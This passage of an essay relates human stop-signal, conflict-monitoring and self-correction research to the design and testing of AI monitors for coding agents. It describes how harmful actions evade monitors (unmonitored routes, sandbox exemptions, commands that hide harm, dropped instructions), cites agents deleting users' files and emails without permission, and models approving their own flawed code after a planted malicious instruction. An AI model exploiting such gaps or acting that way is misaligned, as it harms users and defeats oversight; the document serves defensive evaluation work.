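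The 67% isn't the share of failed stops that never started. Part of the relationship may also come from the arithmetic, since trigger failures lengthen any latency estimate that ignores them. And researchers can't assign people to let their minds wander, so boredom or tiredness might cause both the wandering and the failures. Still, *The balanced mind* also found that people who reported more thoughts unrelated to the task were much less accurate at stopping, although it did not separate late stops from ones that never started.

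Brain recordings also suggest that starting to stop is a separate step. Skippen and colleagues recorded an electrical response in the brain about 100 to 200 ms after the stop tone. The response was larger and came sooner when people stopped than when they failed to. But among people who stopped slowly or often failed to start stopping, it came no sooner on successful trials than on failed ones.

In Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, 113 healthy adults did the task in a brain scanner. Their estimated trigger-failure rates averaged 10.5% and ranged from 2.5% to 45%. Since they failed to stop on 49% of stop trials, the stop command never started in roughly one in five of those failures. People with higher trigger-failure rates had less activity in the substantia nigra during failed stops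 and in the subthalamic nucleus during successful stops. Both are small regions deep in the brain that help to halt movement.

The result for successful stops is more informative than the result for failed ones. People with many trigger failures have more failed trials on which the stop process never started, and this alone could lower their average activity on failed trials. When a stop succeeds, the process almost certainly started, so lower activity suggests that these people engage the stopping network more weakly in general. But the correlations were only about −0.3, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the differences between people. Each person also had just 32 stop trials, so the individual trigger failure rates are quite uncertain.

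Brain damage has a much larger effect. *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation* compared patients who had damage to this region, towards the front of the brain, with healthy people and with patients whose damage was elsewhere. Damage to the region was associated with a more than fivefold increase in trigger failures. The patients also lacked the usual increase in short bursts of brain waves after a stop signal. When a burst did occur, activity over the motor areas then changed normally. Researchers had long taken these patients' high SSRTs to mean that they stopped slowly. It now seems that they can stop normally but often fail to start the stopping process.

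### Knowing a rule without acting on it

In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues coined the term *goal neglect* for failing to follow a rule that a person understands and remembers. In their task, people saw pairs of characters on a screen and had to read aloud the letters on one side. Partway through, a plus sign meant they should now read from the right, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign on trial after trial, yet could state the rule correctly when asked. Goal neglect was most common in people with frontal lobe damage and in people who scored low on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems.

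Giving people more instructions makes goal neglect more likely. In experiments that Duncan and colleagues published in 2008, people neglected a rule more often if the experimenter had explained additional rules at the start, even on trials where those additional rules did not apply. The additional rules gave people more to keep in mind but did not make the trials harder.

Trigger failures may resemble brief episodes of goal neglect. Bissett (2021) writes that in models of trigger failure, people sometimes respond "as if the subject neglected the stop goal." But a trigger failure affects a single trial, while goal neglect can last much longer. One of Skippen and colleagues' participants reported forgetting to stop throughout the first of five blocks, but remembered in the other four.

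Someone who forgets the rule for one block in ten will have about the same average trigger-failure rate as someone whose attention lapses at random on a tenth of trials. A reminder at the start of each block would probably help the person who forgets, but it would help much less with random lapses.

People can also know a rule but fail to act on it because control arrives too late. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often recognise that a habit is irrational but still struggle to resist it. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (Chen, 2026) compared 36 people with OCD and 37 without on a go/no-go learning task. In the people with OCD, brain activity associated with a need for control increased, but it overlapped with the response and seemed to come too late to change it.

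Knowing that someone can state a rule doesn't help us much to predict whether they will act on it, or to explain why they fail if they don't. The same is true of AI monitors. A language model may correctly answer that an agent should never delete a user's files without permission, and then approve a command that deletes them without permission.

### How an AI monitor fails to start

Some actions never reach the monitor. Most of the Codex deletions happened in sessions that no second model was reviewing, so a faster reviewer would have made no difference. OpenAI also exempts actions inside a sandbox from review. This is reasonable if the sandbox works and its contents don't matter much, but the trigger-failure rate is 100% for any harm that is possible inside it. An action can also reach the monitor in a form that hides the harm, as with the `make` command that set off a harmful script.

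Other failures happen after the monitor has detected a problem. If a monitor can only send an alert, somebody has to read it and act on it. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, automated emails sent before the market opened pointed to a fault, but staff did not act on them. A test that checked only whether the software sent such emails would have missed this failure.

A monitor can also run on every action without having the rule it is supposed to enforce. This could happen to Claude Code's classifier if a user's instruction is dropped when the conversation is condensed. Agents lose instructions this way too, as happened when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, began deleting a user's emails without asking first. The cause differs from that of goal neglect, though the two look alike from the outside. Duncan's participants could still state the rule, but a model cannot use an instruction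 that the software has dropped. It would be goal neglect in the strict sense if a model had the instruction in its context and approved the action anyway.

Failures to start are often less random in AI systems than in people, whose attention wanders. An action that bypasses the monitor once will usually bypass it every time, which makes an average rate misleading. If a monitor receives 99% of an agent's ordinary actions, an agent that keeps using the unmonitored route, by accident or on purpose, can do all its damage in the other 1%. A second monitor on the same route as the first would not help, because it would not receive those actions either.

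### A zero-delay test for AI monitors

To detect trigger failures, Verbruggen and colleagues recommend adding some trials on which the stop signal appears at the same time as the go signal. They advise reporting these trials separately and leaving them out of the SSRT estimate. Developers can test an AI monitor similarly by showing it plainly harmful actions and holding each action until the monitor finishes. If the monitor still fails to stop an action, the failure can't be because it responded too late.

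A blocking monitor makes each action wait for its check, so the check can't come too late. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, let through most of the dangerous commands they saw, but none of those failures happened because a tester was too slow.

For a concurrent monitor, developers need to run the test twice, once with the actions on hold and once at normal speed. Suppose they try 200 harmful actions on an isolated test copy of the system. The monitor fails to stop 12 of them (6%) when they are on hold and 60 (30%) at normal speed. In the extended formula, p is 0.06 and the total is 0.30, so the share of races that the monitor loses is (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.94, or about 26%. A faster monitor could reduce the failures from 30% to 6% at best. If the monitor failed to stop 28% on hold and 30% at normal speed, making it faster would barely help.

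Test actions should take the same route as real ones. If developers send them straight to the judging model, the test will measure the model's judgement but miss any action that would not have reached the model in real use. For each failure, the logs should show whether the monitor received the action, what verdict it gave, and whether a stop command reached the agent. Developers can then distinguish gaps in the routing, bad verdicts and unread alerts, which the 6% figure combines.

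The test actions should also be plainly harmful, because a failure on a subtle one may only mean that the case was hard to judge. Developers can add subtler actions later to see how much the monitor depends on an obvious signal, as Haque did with stop signals of different salience. Some test actions should come late in long sessions, after the software has condensed the conversation, because a monitor that passes every test in a fresh session may have lost its instructions by then.

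Holding an action can change the information available to the monitor. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (Bissett, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in data from 8,464 children in a large American study of child development. At zero delay, the stop signal replaced the arrow the children were supposed to respond to, so they never saw it. They stopped on only about 60% of these trials. That might suggest a trigger-failure rate of about 40%, but the children who responded must have been guessing which way the arrow pointed, and its absence may have confused them about what to do. In the same way, a monitor that normally reads the output of each command has nothing to read while the command is on hold. Developers can avoid this by replaying a recorded action together with its output and keeping the agent paused until the verdict arrives.

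A small test can't rule out rare failures. If the monitor stops all 50 harmful actions in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The limit also applies only to actions like the ones tested, so testing 300 versions of the same delete command doesn't show whether the monitor would stop a script that sends its commands by another route.

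## How does a monitor know that a fast response needs checking?

In a stop-signal experiment, a tone signals when to stop. Elsewhere there is usually no tone, so a monitor that can't check everything needs some other sign that a response needs checking. In Norman and Shallice's theory, a supervisory system steps in when routine is not enough, but the theory doesn't explain how the system detects this. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) objects that such theories leave control as a little person in the head who "just knows" when to intervene. It proposes that the brain uses a conflict signal, a measure of the competition between possible responses, and applies more control when competition is high.

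### Measuring competition

The word RED in blue ink partly activates two answers, "red" and "blue". Botvinick and colleagues took existing computer models of the Stroop task and similar tasks and added a unit that measures how active the competing responses are at the same moment. For two responses that inhibit each other, the measure comes down to a product:

conflict = a₁ × a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two responses, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Conflict is zero when only one response is active and greatest when both are fully active.

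The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had proposed a different measure around 1960. It multiplies the average activation by the entropy, the uncertainty in bits about which response will win. The table compares the two measures.

| Activations | Product | Berlyne's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

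The product of the two activations doesn't always distinguish a close contest from a lopsided one. Activations of 0.3 and 0.3 give the same product, 0.09, as 0.9 and 0.1, although the first two are equal and in the second pair one response is clearly stronger. Berlyne's measure does distinguish these two cases.

A monitor that relied on conflict alone would miss confident errors. If the wrong response has an activation of 0.99 and the right one 0.01, both measures of conflict are close to zero. They would have the same values if the activations were swapped, because they depend on how evenly matched the responses are and not on which one is correct.

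### From conflict to control

In the second half of their paper, Botvinick and colleagues let the conflict on one trial set the amount of control on the next:

C(t+1) = λ C(t) + (1 − λ) [α E(t) + β]

C(t) is the level of control on trial t, E(t) is the total conflict during that trial, and α and β are scaling constants. In the flanker task, more control focuses attention more tightly on the middle letter. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly control changes. For the flanker task the researchers set it to 0.5, so a difficult trial's influence halves with each later trial. For the Stroop task they set it to 0.95, so the influence takes about 14 trials to halve.

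This loop can't correct the response that caused the conflict, because it only prepares the system for the next one. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2018) describes a faster mechanism. In the model, competition between two responses activates the subthalamic nucleus, one of the regions that help to halt movement. This temporarily raises the level of activity that any response needs to proceed. The pause gives slower control processes time to suppress the habitual response and strengthen the correct one. Like a blocking monitor, this mechanism delays the action, but only if the responses compete.

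### What people do after conflict and errors

Botvinick and colleagues tested their loop against three findings about behaviour. In the flanker task, misleading letters distract people less if the previous trial also had them. In the Stroop task, mismatched words interfere less when mismatches are common. After an error, people respond more slowly and more accurately for a few trials. The loop reproduced all three patterns, although the researchers chose its constants separately for each task. Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021), in *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, review later experiments and find that people can adjust by demanding more evidence before they respond or by paying less attention to distractions, and that they often do both after an error.

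Brain scans suggest that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict between responses. It is more active when people name the colour of a mismatched word, and also when they must choose among several equally good answers. The theory also predicts that people relax their control when mismatched words are rare, so each one causes more conflict. In a 2000 study by Carter and colleagues, the region responded more strongly to mismatched words when they were rare.

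Errors also produce an electrical signal over the front of the head, which begins at about the moment the muscles start to respond and peaks 100 to 150 ms later. Botvinick and colleagues explain this signal as conflict between the wrong response and the correct one. People often respond before they have finished processing the stimulus. Processing continues, and the correct response becomes active just after they have made the wrong one, so conflict peaks after the response. On difficult trials that people get right, it peaks before the response. The conflict signal therefore works best as a warning when people were going to succeed anyway, and on many errors it comes too late to prevent the mistake.

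In one experiment, people had to wait two seconds before answering, and their errors produced no such signal, probably because the competition between answers had settled by then. This fits the arithmetic of confident errors, since no competition remains to measure once the wrong answer has won outright.

Errors that come from a strong habit may also lead to less correction afterwards. In *Motor inhibition errors and interference suppression errors differ systematically*, Porth, Mattes and Stahl (2024) studied 30 people and compared errors that came from a strong impulse to respond to a stimulus's location with errors that came from responding to a distractor.

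| | Impulse errors | Distraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 539 ms | 788 ms |
| Errors that people corrected | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Slowing on the next trial | 12 ms | 29 ms |

People may have noticed their impulse errors and still done less about them. The early electrical signal was about the same size for both kinds of error, and a later signal, which researchers associate with awareness of an error, tended to be larger for impulse errors.

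### Is it conflict, or memory?

The main rival explanation is that people learn associations between stimuli and responses, which produce the same pattern without any measurement of conflict. *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?* (Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche, 2015) presents the sceptics' case that the experiments contain many regularities unrelated to conflict that people could learn.

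In a flanker task with only two letters, S and H, a mismatched trial that follows another mismatched trial either repeats the whole display or changes every letter. A mismatched trial that follows a matched one repeats some letters and changes others. A partial repeat slows people down because the repeated letters bring back the previous response, which is now wrong. People would therefore seem to handle conflict better after conflict, even if their attention had not changed.

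A second regularity is how often each word appears in each ink color. If a Stroop experiment shows RED in red ink more often than in blue or green, people can learn to predict the answer from the word, which speeds up matched trials and makes mismatched ones look harder.

Researchers have since designed tasks that remove these regularities. *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect* (Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues, 2025) combined 311 experiments on how conflict on one trial affects the next. The effect was 1.28 standard deviations in experiments that left the regularities in and 0.95 in experiments designed to minimise them. Memory for earlier trials therefore seems to account for some of the effect, but not all of it. The literature showed signs of publication bias, so both figures may be too high, although a standard correction did not change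 them.

In the same analysis, conflict in one task had a large effect on later trials of that task (1.54) but only a small effect on a different task (0.27). Most of what people adjust after conflict is therefore specific to the task. The effect also does not appear in every task. In the memory version of the flanker task in *Strategic attention to memory*, people were less distracted when conflict was frequent, but in most comparisons conflict on one trial did not affect the next.

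Egner (2014), in *Creatures of habit (and control)*, takes the middle position that people learn at several levels at once, from specific pairings of stimulus and response to more abstract lessons about how much attention a situation requires. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. A monitor that measures competition can react to a new situation if the policy hesitates. A monitor that has learned which situations cause trouble can flag a case even when the policy doesn't hesitate, but only if the case resembles earlier ones.

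### Doubt about a wrong answer

Reasoning problems have tempting wrong answers too. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* gives a famous example, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, most university students answer 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10.

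Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people who give a wrong intuitive answer fail to notice that it conflicts with a rule they know, or notice the conflict and give the answer anyway. In the terms used for AI monitors, the first is a failure to detect the problem and the second is a failure to override the fast response.

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, tried to separate the two by asking people how confident they were. In one problem, a psychologist picks one description at random from those of 995 women and 5 men. It describes Jo, an engineering student who likes loud music and beer. Most people conclude that Jo is a man, although the group sizes make a woman far more likely. A matched problem without a conflict reverses the group sizes, so that they and the description both suggest a man.

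The 247 students in the first experiment got only 20% of the conflict problems right, compared with 95% of the matched ones. But their confidence was about 10 percentage points lower on the conflict problems, even when the researchers counted only wrong answers. The difference appeared on the first problem, so practice with the task can't explain it. In a second experiment, with 147 students and a different kind of problem, confidence dropped by about the same amount.

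People don't express this doubt when they explain their reasoning. In an earlier study, De Neys and a colleague asked people to think aloud, and those who gave the tempting answer hardly ever mentioned the group sizes. Yet in a brain-scanning study, the anterior cingulate cortex was more active on conflict problems, whether or not people got them right. So what people say about their reasoning can be a poor guide to whether they detected a conflict.

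People rated their confidence after they had answered, so their doubt may have come too late to affect the answer. But in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, people who gave the tempting wrong answer were slower as well as less confident than people who solved problems without a conflict, which suggests that the competition began before they answered. Experiments that ask for a quick first answer and then a considered one can separate the stages further.

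De Neys and colleagues also acknowledge another interpretation of the drop in confidence. People may weigh the description against the numbers and find the description more convincing. They would then be less sure because the evidence was mixed, without sensing that they had made a mistake. This distinction matters less for a monitor than for the debate about human rationality, since mixed evidence is a reasonable ground for checking the response in either case.

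### People who show no doubt

An average drop of 10 points in confidence could come from everyone losing 10 points, or from half the people losing 20 and the other half losing none. Later studies did find people whose confidence didn't drop. Mevel and colleagues reported in 2015 that a sizeable share of those who gave the wrong answer to one type of probability problem showed no sign of detecting the conflict.

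One explanation for missed conflicts is that people don't know the relevant rule well enough for it to compete with their intuition. Several studies have found that people with a better grasp of the rules are more likely to detect conflicts. De Neys and colleagues found a similar difference between age groups. Confidence fell by 10 points on conflict problems among 16-year-olds, but by only 4 among 13-year-olds. On the first problem about group sizes, the older group's average confidence was 67% after a wrong answer and 82% on a problem without conflict. The younger group's was 83% and 82%. Each of these four averages comes from fewer than 30 people, so the overall difference between 10 and 4 points is more reliable. De Neys and colleagues attribute it to conflict monitoring that is still developing, but weaker knowledge of probability could have contributed.

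Another explanation is that people misread the problem. Someone who reads "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1" will correctly work out that the ball costs 10 cents. They have no conflict to detect, because their answer fits the problem as they understood it. More careful arithmetic wouldn't help them, although rereading the question might.

A monitor can't detect that an action breaks a rule it doesn't have, and it will judge an action sensible if it shares the policy's misreading of the situation. For example, if an agent wrongly takes a folder to be temporary and the monitor relies on the agent's description of it, neither has any reason to doubt this. Claude Code avoids this particular problem by withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier.

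### A controller that decides when to think again

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The gap between the highest probabilities is an obvious substitute for a conflict signal, and software can measure it. He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, tested whether a trained controller could do better. Their system, IDPR, treats a model's quick answer as a prepotent response, which it either releases or suppresses.

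A small mathematics model first writes a bare answer, about five tokens long on average. The controller then examines the question, the answer and a set of measurements: how probable the model found its own tokens, how far the top candidate led the runner-up, whether the answer was in a usable format, how long it took, and so on. From these it predicts how much a slower reasoning model would improve on this answer, and what that would cost. The two predictions give a score:

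S = predicted gain − λ × predicted cost

Here λ sets how much cost matters. If S reaches a threshold, the system discards the quick answer and runs the slow model. To train the controller, He and Feng ran both models on the same problems and recorded which answers were correct. They used 2,000 separate problems to choose the threshold, then tested the system on 5,000 new ones.

IDPR sent 8.2% of the test problems, or 410, to the slow model, and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. He and Feng compared it with simpler rules that also picked 410 problems. The best of these picked the problems where the model had assigned the lowest probability to the tokens in its answer, and it raised accuracy to 48.22%.

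He and Feng report that 27% of IDPR's interventions replaced a wrong answer with a right one. That figure and the change in accuracy together show how often the slow model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| How the system picked 410 problems | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55 | 112 | −57 |
| Smallest lead over the runner-up token | 47 | 50 | −3 |
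| Least probable tokens | 87 | 71 | +16 |
| IDPR | 111 | 60 | +51 |

On the random sample, the slow model changed twice as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The controller therefore had to find the answers that this particular slow model would improve, not just the doubtful ones.

The lead over the runner-up is the closest equivalent to the conflict signal in Botvinick's theory, but picking the problems with the smallest leads corrected slightly fewer errors than picking at random. These problems also needed the longest slow reasoning, which suggests that many were hard for both models. A small lead may have indicated that a problem was difficult, but not that a second attempt would succeed. Tokens can also compete for harmless reasons, such as when 0.5 and 1/2 are both likely ways to write the same answer.

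Half of the test problems were school-level word problems, and the other half were harder. On the school-level problems, the rule based on token probability did about as well as IDPR. On the harder ones, where the quick model was wrong almost two-thirds of the time, the rule lowered accuracy from 35.60% to 35.40%, while IDPR raised it to 36.88%.

If the random sample is typical, the slow model could have corrected roughly 670 of the 5,000 answers, but IDPR found only 111 of them, partly because of the limit on how often it could call the slow model. But a stricter threshold, which sent just 2.1% of problems to the slow model, was hardly more precise, at 27.6%. The controller's highest scores were therefore not much more reliable than its moderately high ones.

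The improvement also required much more computation, with the average output rising from about 5 tokens per problem to 519. Releasing every quick answer would have scored slightly better on He and Feng's own measure, which subtracts a penalty for computation. They add that the threshold may need adjusting for other models or other kinds of problem. One would expect this weakness in a monitor that learns from past cases.

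### Colour words and altered puzzles

Researchers have also given language models versions of the human tasks. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), Patel, Wang and Fan showed models images of colour words and asked them to name the ink colours. With short lists, the models did worse when word and ink disagreed, somewhat as people do. As the lists grew longer, their accuracy on mismatched words fell towards chance, although they could still read the words almost perfectly. The models could evidently follow the instruction, but they followed it less reliably as the task got longer.

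Altered puzzles test for a different habit, recalling a familiar solution. If the bat-and-ball problem said that the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball, the ball would cost 10 cents. This change makes the problem easier for people, but a model trained on many copies of the original might answer 5 cents. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple problems with small changes like this one. Changing a single phrase could reduce the performance of leading models of the time by 60%.

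Models have improved greatly since then, and many current ones may solve these particular puzzles. A published puzzle can also end up in training data, which makes the altered version familiar too, so a fair test needs new alterations each time.

Low accuracy on such tests shows that the model followed its habit, but not whether it registered any conflict, just as the students' wrong answers about Jo didn't show whether they had doubts. To find out, researchers could copy the design of De Neys and colleagues. They would give the model each puzzle in two versions, one where the familiar answer is right and one where it is wrong, and compare its confidence in that answer. If confidence drops on the altered version, a monitor could use the drop as a signal to check the answer, even when the model gets the puzzle wrong. If confidence stays the same, a monitor that looks for hesitation will miss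 the error.

Other work from 2025 suggests that models often do produce usable signs of error. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a reasoning model's internal activity and could predict to some extent whether its answers were correct, though the classifiers worked less well on new topics. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes expressed uncertainty while working on an unanswerable question and then gave a confident final answer. As with the students' doubts about Jo, a sign of trouble was present but did not change the answer.

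### When the policy has no doubts

If a system checks only the actions its fast policy has low confidence in, a better slow monitor won't catch the harmful actions the policy takes with high confidence. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are harmful. It has low confidence in 25 of the harmful ones and complete confidence in the other 15. If the system sends only the 100 actions with the lowest confidence to a slow monitor, the monitor can catch at most 25 of the 40, even if it never makes a mistake, because it never receives the other 15.

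Catching confident errors requires a trigger that doesn't depend on the policy's confidence. Codex sends actions to its reviewer when they reach outside the sandbox, and the agent has to wait for the review even when its confidence is high. Some robots use a fast anomaly detector that compares the current scene with past experience and calls a slower model if the scene looks unfamiliar. These triggers can also miss errors. For example, an anomaly detector may not flag a dangerous action in a familiar setting.

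Developers can test whether a monitor misses more harmful actions when the policy is confident by grouping known harmful actions by the policy's confidence and reporting the miss rate for each group. A single average can look reassuring if the policy hesitated in most of the test cases. For example, a monitor that caught all 25 hesitant cases and missed all 15 confident ones would have an overall miss rate of 37.5%.

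## When the slow check runs, does it correct the error?

Even when a trigger starts a slow check, the check may not correct the error. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to know both the fast answer and the answer after checking.

### Two answers to the same problem

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues described a two-response method. People first give whatever answer comes to mind, as quickly as they can. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Thompson's participants spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed the first. But some may have ignored the instruction to hurry and thought the problem through before their first answer.

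*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) made that much harder. In two of its four experiments, people had three seconds for the first answer, about as long as other participants needed just to read the problem and click on an option. In two, they also had to remember a pattern of four dots, which leaves less capacity for slow reasoning. There were two kinds of problem. In one, which resembled the problem about Jo, people read that a group contained 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers and that one member was strong, then chose whether this person was more likely to be a technician or a boxer. In the other, syllogisms, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For instance, "roses are flowers" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

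The table covers only problems where the tempting answer is wrong. Its last column comes from a later experiment in which 44 people did the Stroop task the same way, with 750 milliseconds to give their first answer.

| First and final answer | Group sizes | Syllogisms | Stroop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% | 27.2% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% | 5.5% |
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% | 65.4% |
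| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

On the problems about group sizes, people's first answer was wrong 66.8% of the time, and they corrected 15% of those errors (10.1 / 66.8). They corrected 11% of their errors on the syllogisms and 83% on the Stroop task.

Most of the right final answers had needed no correction. Among them, the first answer was already right in 75% of cases for group sizes, 88% for syllogisms and 71% for the Stroop task. Each reasoning problem offered only two options, but guessing can't easily explain this, because on matched problems where the tempting answer was right, people were right both times in 90% of cases for group sizes and 73% for syllogisms. Slow thinking before the first answer didn't produce the right first answers either, since they were no less common when people had a deadline or dots to remember.

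The Stroop figures are less certain. The experimenters discarded about 42% of the trials, mostly because people missed the deadline. If every missed deadline counts as a wrong first answer, the share of correct final answers that were correct from the start falls from 71% to 47%.

The gap between 83% and 11–15% is still too large to ignore. A second look seems to correct errors when there is a reliable way to recognise them. Someone who has just said "red" to a word in blue ink knows what to look for and only has to look at the ink again, whereas someone who has just answered "boxer" sees the same numbers and persuasive description as before.

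### Correction or justification

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all held that fast thinking supplies the tempting answer and slow thinking sometimes corrects it. Several findings fit this account. People get more reasoning problems wrong under a deadline, and right answers tend to take longer than wrong ones. The psychologist Shane Frederick noticed from scribbles in the margin that people who solved problems like the bat and ball had often considered the tempting answer first. In the two-response experiments, people corrected wrong answers more often than they changed right answers to wrong ones.

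But as Bago and De Neys point out, a slow right answer doesn't show that a wrong one came first, because the person may have reasoned slowly from the start. They propose that fast thinking produces more than one intuition, some from stereotypes and some from familiar logical rules, and that their relative strength determines the answer. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticises the broader assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers that the other can't.

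If slow thinking rarely changes an answer, it may often justify it instead. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found evidence of this in 1975. They showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards would test a rule such as "if there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Most people chose the B and the 3 because the rule mentions them. The 3 is a mistake, since the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. When the rule said there was *not* a 3 on the other side, people made the same choice, which was now correct. When asked for their reasons, they tended to give ones that suited the choice, saying they were looking for a card that would confirm the first rule but for one that would break the second.

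Other research on decisions supports this. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI monitors, cites classic findings that people invest more in a failing course of action if they started it themselves, and that they remember the options they chose more favourably than those they rejected.

In the two-response results, extra thinking led to little correction, raising accuracy by about 7 percentage points on group sizes and 2 on syllogisms. The results can't show how often people justify their first answer, because someone who invents a reason for it and someone who doesn't think at all both leave it unchanged. People sometimes correct their first answer and sometimes justify it, and the time they spend thinking is poor evidence of which they did.

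### When a language model reviews its own answer

Researchers use much the same procedure with language models, in which the model answers, reviews its answer, and answers again. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that without outside feedback, the models of the time often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems. Some earlier successes had depended on information about whether the first answer was right, which a monitor in real use would not have.

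*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that whether the review corrects errors depends on the task. One task, SAT, gives the model a long logical formula and asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies it, which is hard to find but easy to check. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose answers are hard to check without knowing the subject. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how the review changed the models' first answers.

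| Model | SAT: wrong answers corrected | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers corrected | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam, the review changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. Every model's score still rose slightly because most first answers were wrong, so even a low rate of correction fixed more answers than the review lost. Many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which would explain why the models changed them so easily.

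As with people, review worked far better when there was a way to check the answer. Stav and colleagues also found that review tended to help more when answers were easier to verify, this time among the smaller tasks within a third test. They used language models, though, to judge how verifiable each task was.

A model can also revise too much. In a word game where the model gives a one-word clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse. A reviewer that replaces nearly every answer is no better at telling good answers from bad ones than a reviewer that approves them all.

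Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often appear to check themselves. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this checking in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located each point in the working where the model reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the checks left the answer as it was, right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the working, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

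This looks a lot like justification, but many of the first answers were right, and a good check should confirm right answers. The study also counted only what came after a first complete answer, so it left out any errors that the models caught earlier in their working.

Other evidence suggests that models that lack the skill of self-criticism can learn it. The forum essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* describes a 2025 study in which reasoning models often repeated the same error when they criticised their own solutions. A modest amount of training on critiques and a structured revision process together led to large gains on hard mathematics problems.

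Better models might also correct a smaller share of their own errors, because they no longer make the easy ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that the stronger model's errors are deeper. But the models were old, and the results of Stav and colleagues show no such trend. Gemini Pro had by far the best first answers on the exam, and its correction rate was in the middle of the group.

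### The same error in someone else's words

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error was part of the user's message, and in the other it was part of the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

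blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in its own text) / P(right answer | same error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0 means that a model recovers equally well from its own errors and from errors that seem to come from someone else, and a blind spot of 1 means that it never recovers from its own. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. These models evidently could correct most of the errors they missed, since they did so when the same errors seemed to come from someone else.

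Tsui traces this to training. Ordinary training sets consist mostly of polished answers, so a typical example contains no correction. The examples used to train reasoning models are full of phrases like "wait" and "hold on". Training one small model on about 5,300 such examples cut its blind spot on school-level word problems from 97% to 35%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

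The 64.5% figure applies to errors that the experimenter planted. When Tsui presented models with real model errors as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models therefore corrected some errors when these were attributed to someone else, but still missed about nine in ten.

Khullar and colleagues studied the same problem in monitors. They asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was, and compared ratings given in a fresh conversation with ratings given right after the model had taken the action itself. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when they had just taken it. In one setting, a malicious instruction hidden in the project led models to write code with a security flaw, and they were five times as likely to approve that code right after writing it as in a fresh conversation.

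The ratings also became less informative. On one set of programming tasks, a model rating code in a fresh conversation scored working code above faulty code in about 99% of pairs. When the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the figure was 89%. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The drop depended on whether the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation.

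More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias, which seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have only a small blind spot. But Tsui's models could correct an answer they were still writing, whereas Khullar and colleagues had models judge an action they had already chosen. Tsui also planted the errors, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias much weaker when a model rated actions that were not really its own. A developer who tests a monitor on ready-made examples could easily miss this bias.

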